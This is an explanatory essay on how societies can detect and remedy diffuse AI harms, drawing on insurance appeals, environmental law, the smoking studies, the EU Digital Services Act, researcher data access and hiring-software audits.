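Health insurance provides some of the best figures on appeals. KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients with HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44 percent of the denials that patients appealed. These figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American health program for older people, insurers refused advance approval for treatment 3.2 million times that year. Patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of these refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 82 percent of those they appealed. The roughly 2.8 million unappealed refusals were probably correct more often, but if even one in ten was wrong, about 280,000 patients missed a reversal, almost as many as the roughly 300,000 who got one.

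These patients knew that the insurer had refused and usually had a doctor who could say the treatment was necessary. Rejected job applicants have neither advantage, so they will probably appeal less often and with less success.

Credit reports are a more encouraging example. In a 2012 study for the US Federal Trade Commission, researchers helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About one in five got at least one error corrected, and one in 20 had their credit score rise enough to put them in a better risk category. Colorado's right to correct personal data should work for mistakes people can recognize, such as a loan that isn't theirs, but few people could recognize a biased score.

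Rights to an explanation have also helped people backed by an organization. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court ordered Uber to give several drivers more information about automated decisions, including decisions to remove them from the app. A drivers' union supported the case, which took almost three years and would have been hard for a driver to pursue alone.

### Should regulators replace lawsuits?

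In 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, the law professor Margot Kaminski warned that AI laws were neglecting the individual. In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), she calls the approach behind most of these laws risk regulation. It is meant to reduce harm across society, usually before it occurs. It typically gives injured people neither compensation nor a way to challenge what happened to them.

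She thinks this omission means that people don't recover their losses and that companies have less reason to be careful, because they expect to pay nothing. It also denies people a fair hearing, which treats them with dignity even when they lose. Lawsuits can expose documents that regulators never saw, and public anger may then push a regulator to act. Without this pressure, she thinks, regulatory capture is more likely.

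Legislators answered part of this criticism by adding rights to complain and to an explanation, which the draft lacked, but they didn't add compensation.

Kaminski also gives the best reasons for preferring regulation. AI's harms often affect many people at once, are hard to trace to a cause, and may consist of a risk that hasn't yet injured anyone. Each victim also has little reason to act alone. She compares these harms to environmental damage, which governments mostly try to prevent through rules instead of leaving each victim to sue.

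This reply is convincing for a one-point gap in interview rates. A regulator with a vendor's records can show that the gap exists and order the vendor to remove it without identifying the 5,000 people who lost an interview. Individual lawsuits can't do this well, because each applicant has to prove that she was one of those people, and nobody knows who they are.

But that doesn't justify giving up lawsuits, and Kaminski wants both. In Australia the government itself was breaking the law, so welfare recipients needed a court that could rule against it. The Dutch parents needed compensation as well as a report on how the program chose whom to check.

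A regulator that waits for victims to complain is also a poor substitute for lawsuits. New York City's agency reviewed 32 companies' compliance with the hiring law and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, without a complaint from any applicant.

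## Do environmental and public health rules fit these harms better?

Environmental regulators don't expect victims to work out what made them ill. The European Environment Agency estimated that fine particles in the air caused at least 239,000 deaths in the EU in 2022, but nobody could list the people who died. In Britain, no death certificate named air pollution as a cause until 2020, when a coroner ruled that it had contributed to the death of a nine-year-old London girl seven years earlier.

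Smuha considers environmental law a useful model for AI because environmental and AI harms are similar. One car trip or one biased ranking does little damage, but millions of them add up, and the damage may not appear for years. Responsibility is also spread among many people and companies. No single driver causes a city's smog, and a model's developer, a software vendor and an employer may all contribute to one unfair job rejection.

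Lawsuits work badly in both fields, partly because victims don't know they were harmed or lose too little to sue. Smuha adds that people may have agreed to the practice. Someone who gives an app her personal data in return for a free service has little reason to object, but a company can use what it learns from her to target people who never agreed.

### How researchers proved that smoking kills

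A British man with lung cancer in 1950 couldn't prove that cigarettes had caused it. Most British men smoked, the cancer took decades to develop, and some nonsmokers got it too. German researchers had linked lung cancer to smoking in 1939 and 1943, but few people outside Germany noticed.

In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients with 709 other hospital patients. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, while 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group had never smoked. Critics could still object that sick people might misremember how much they had smoked.

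So in 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to all of Britain's roughly 60,000 doctors, most of them still healthy, and asked about their smoking. About 40,000 sent usable replies. When one of them died, government registrars told the researchers the cause. By 1956, 84 of the men had died of lung cancer. The yearly rate was 0.07 per 1,000 among nonsmokers and 1.66 per 1,000 among the heaviest smokers, about 24 times as high. For a heavy smoker with lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused it was therefore

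(1.66 − 0.07) ÷ 1.66 ≈ 96 percent.

Doll and Hill didn't need data from tobacco companies, because the doctors they studied knew how much they smoked and the state recorded their deaths. A study of hiring programs would be harder, because employers and vendors hold both kinds of data. Applicants don't know which program scored them, and no government office records the interviews they didn't get.

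Effective rules took much longer than the research. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, put warnings on packets in 1971 and banned most other advertising in 2003. Manufacturers exploited any remaining uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the American company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. The share of British adults who smoke fell from 45 percent in 1974 to about 12 percent in 2023, though taxes and changing attitudes also contributed.

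Secondhand smoke is a closer match for a slightly biased hiring program, because its effect is much smaller. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported on more than 91,000 nonsmoking Japanese wives and found more lung cancer among those whose husbands smoked. A 1997 review of 37 studies estimated that living with a smoker raised a nonsmoker's risk by 24 percent. The probability that smoke caused a particular exposed nonsmoker's cancer was therefore 19 percent (0.24 ÷ 1.24), which is too low to win a lawsuit on statistics alone. England still banned smoking in enclosed workplaces and public places in 2007.

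Regulators can therefore act on a small effect without knowing which people it harmed. But the ban came 26 years after Hirayama's study. Cigarettes changed little in that time, whereas a vendor may replace the model in its hiring program within a year.

### Rules that don't need a victim

Smuha takes three groups of measures from environmental law. The first is public oversight. Before a European authority approves a project such as a motorway, it must study the likely effects on the environment and let the public comment. Under a similar rule for AI, a city that wanted a program to flag suspicious benefit claims would first publish an assessment of how the program might affect people's rights, democracy and the rule of law, and let anyone respond. If the city went ahead, it would have to check the program for bias, keep records and let independent auditors examine it. If the Dutch tax agency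 had followed such a rule in 2013, someone might have asked why its program used parents' nationality.

The second measure is independent monitoring. The European Environment Agency collects information on the state of the environment whether or not anyone has broken a rule. An equivalent agency for AI could track, for example, how many growths doctors find without AI assistance, or how many graduates get their first job in occupations that use AI heavily. This is the most promising of Smuha's measures for accumulating harm, because such an agency could notice a change that no single product had caused.

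The third is a set of rights that people can use without proving they were harmed. Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. People can also comment on many decisions and challenge them in court. Countries may limit court access to those with a sufficient interest, but environmental groups generally qualify.

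Smuha wants similar rights for AI, and a Dutch case suggests they could work. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the government from using SyRI, a program that combined personal data from several agencies to look for possible fraud. Civil liberties groups and a trade union brought the case, and they didn't have to find anyone the program had wrongly flagged.

These rights apply mainly to public authorities, so they would do little about a supermarket chain's hiring program. Smuha suggests exploring whether to extend them to private companies whose systems significantly affect society, such as social media platforms, while protecting legitimate business secrets.

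### Systemic risks under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for "systemic risks", including harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health, children and users' mental well-being (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These companies must reduce the risks they find, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Courts haven't settled whether individuals can sue over a breach.

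The Act can apply to harm that builds up without any incident. On November 6, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. Any one of these videos might be harmless, but the Commission objects to the repetition. It also faults TikTok's assessment of the risk and its efforts to reduce it.

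AI chatbots are starting to come under the same rules. On August 31, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act and has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat service. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess, but this is uncertain. This matters because users are more likely to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot through conversation than through web searches.

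There is little evidence so far that the assessments make people safer, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the reports don't address whether they do. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, and its auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The audit made the problem public but didn't fix it. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated the risk as coming mostly from images made elsewhere, even though it is under investigation over such images from its own chatbot, Grok.

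A company can also assess the same danger every year without reducing it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, concerns scam advertisements that Facebook and Instagram users in the EU have seen billions of times. The Commission found that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest this. If the finding stands, the reports will have failed to protect users, but they will also make it hard for Meta to argue that it didn't know about the danger. The Commission has imposed large fines under the Act, including €550 million on the online marketplace AliExpress over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

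### A year of data requests

Researchers have been able to request nonpublic data from the largest platforms since October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported. A national regulator vets the researchers before asking the company for the data. That week, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch requested figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many only read Google's AI summary. This is a good use of the law because Google could answer with totals that reveal nothing about individual users, and those totals might show a gradual loss of readers that no news site could explain from its own records.

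Regulators have been slow to approve researchers' requests for nonpublic data. They had approved none by the time of a September talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, according to notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most requests because most of the platforms have their European base in Ireland. According to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure, publish their results free of charge and show that they need the data they request.

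Most of these conditions are reasonable, but the last one is hard to meet. *Seeing in the dark* points out that researchers have to specify the data they need with only partial knowledge of the platforms that hold it. Doll and Hill, by contrast, knew exactly what a death certificate contained. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) published advice for other applicants in *If at first you don’t succeed* after a regulator turned down their request.

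Platforms have also restricted research access to public posts, which should be easier to study. According to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026), X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later. Meta has since agreed to new protections for American teenagers, and Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether they work. A British taskforce she worked for concluded in September that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The EU can at least compel some cooperation. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to open its data to researchers and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, 2026, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*).

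### Canada's questionnaire and New York's audits

Canada has required impact assessments for AI in its federal government since 2020. Before a department uses a program to make or support decisions about people, it must fill out a questionnaire that places the program at one of four impact levels, and publish the results. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as getting an outside review and having a human make the final decision.

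By 2024, a university project had counted about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, while federal departments had published fewer than two dozen assessments. Many of the tools didn't need an assessment, because they were older than the rule or made no decisions about people, but outsiders couldn't easily tell which ones. In November 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems, which should make missing assessments easier to spot. Private employers don't have to publish assessments or list their systems in a register.

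New York City's hiring law covers private employers, though few have published the audits it requires. Even if every employer complied, the audits could miss discrimination against disabled or older people, because the auditor only compares how often the hiring software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The law also sets no minimum score, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the software.

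However, publication alone has reduced pollution. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, where neighbors and journalists can look up every factory. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, although other regulations and changes in how factories counted their releases may explain some of the drop. New York's employers post their audits on their own websites, where hardly anyone will compare them, so a central database would be a cheap improvement.

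### What would an air monitor measure?

An air monitor measures fine particles in micrograms per cubic meter, and a reading means the same thing in Lisbon as in Warsaw. One station can represent a whole neighborhood because everyone there breathes roughly the same air. AI has no comparable standard measure or shared exposure. TikTok shows each user a different feed, and an hour with a chatbot may comfort one person but isolate another.

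Smuha accepts that AI's harms to society are harder to measure than pollution. She proposes breaking an abstract interest into concrete parts, as researchers do when they rank countries on the rule of law. For a program that flags benefit claims, a monitoring agency could record how often appeals succeed and whether claimants receive reasons. These figures would be useful, but people could reasonably disagree about how much each matters.

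Pollution is also easier to separate from the product that causes it. Nobody benefits from soot, and a steelworks can filter it out and still make steel. A hiring program is similar, because the vendor can correct a bias and keep selling the program. A chatbot is different, because the same warm conversation that makes one lonely user dependent may help another. The environmental analogy is therefore stronger for hiring than for companionship.

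*Governing Hyperobjects*, which compares AI to global warming, recommends building rules into the technology itself instead of relying on regulators, for example through smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically. But global warming is among the hardest environmental problems, and governments have done much better with others. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990, largely because lead disappeared from gasoline and food cans. A rule built into software would also not help with a one-point gap in interview rates unless someone measured the gap.

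The figures on lead come from a national survey that tests the blood of a random sample of Americans. AI regulators could copy this method by sampling people instead of products. They might ask randomly chosen chatbot users about loneliness every few months and, with their permission, look at some of their conversations.

Detecting rare effects would require very large samples. If 0.15 percent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, a regulator would need about 110,000 people in each survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 0.2 percent. For a chatbot with 800 million users, that rise would mean another 400,000 people showing these signs. Few regulators could recruit so many volunteers, but the company could draw the sample from its own records under the regulator's supervision.

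AI researchers also have an advantage over Doll and Hill, who could not have randomly assigned people to smoke. Platforms constantly test new features on randomly chosen users, and according to Bruns, researchers have asked to see the results. If TikTok gave a random half of a group of users a feed that limited repeated videos about sadness, then surveyed everyone's mood after six months, the comparison could show whether the repetition did harm. Fewer people would have to rely on correlations that a company can dispute for decades.

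For hiring, regulators need pooled records more than new experiments. They could require each vendor to submit results from all its customers, broken down by employer. Applicants could state their race or disability on a separate form that employers never see.

Better data won't help if companies treat assessments as paperwork. Full environmental reviews of American federal projects took four and a half years on average in the 2010s, and the final documents averaged more than 600 pages. The law that requires these reviews makes an agency consider the harm but doesn't make it choose the least harmful option. In Europe, a platform that finds a systemic risk will probably have to write a data protection assessment as well, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026).

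A shorter assessment could be more useful if it contained a prediction that someone later checked. Meta, for example, might have to forecast how often people will see scam advertisements next year and explain how its new measures will reduce that number. An auditor would then count the views in a random sample. If Meta had predicted that views would halve and they hadn't changed, the Commission could order it to verify its advertisers' identities without waiting for a fourth report.
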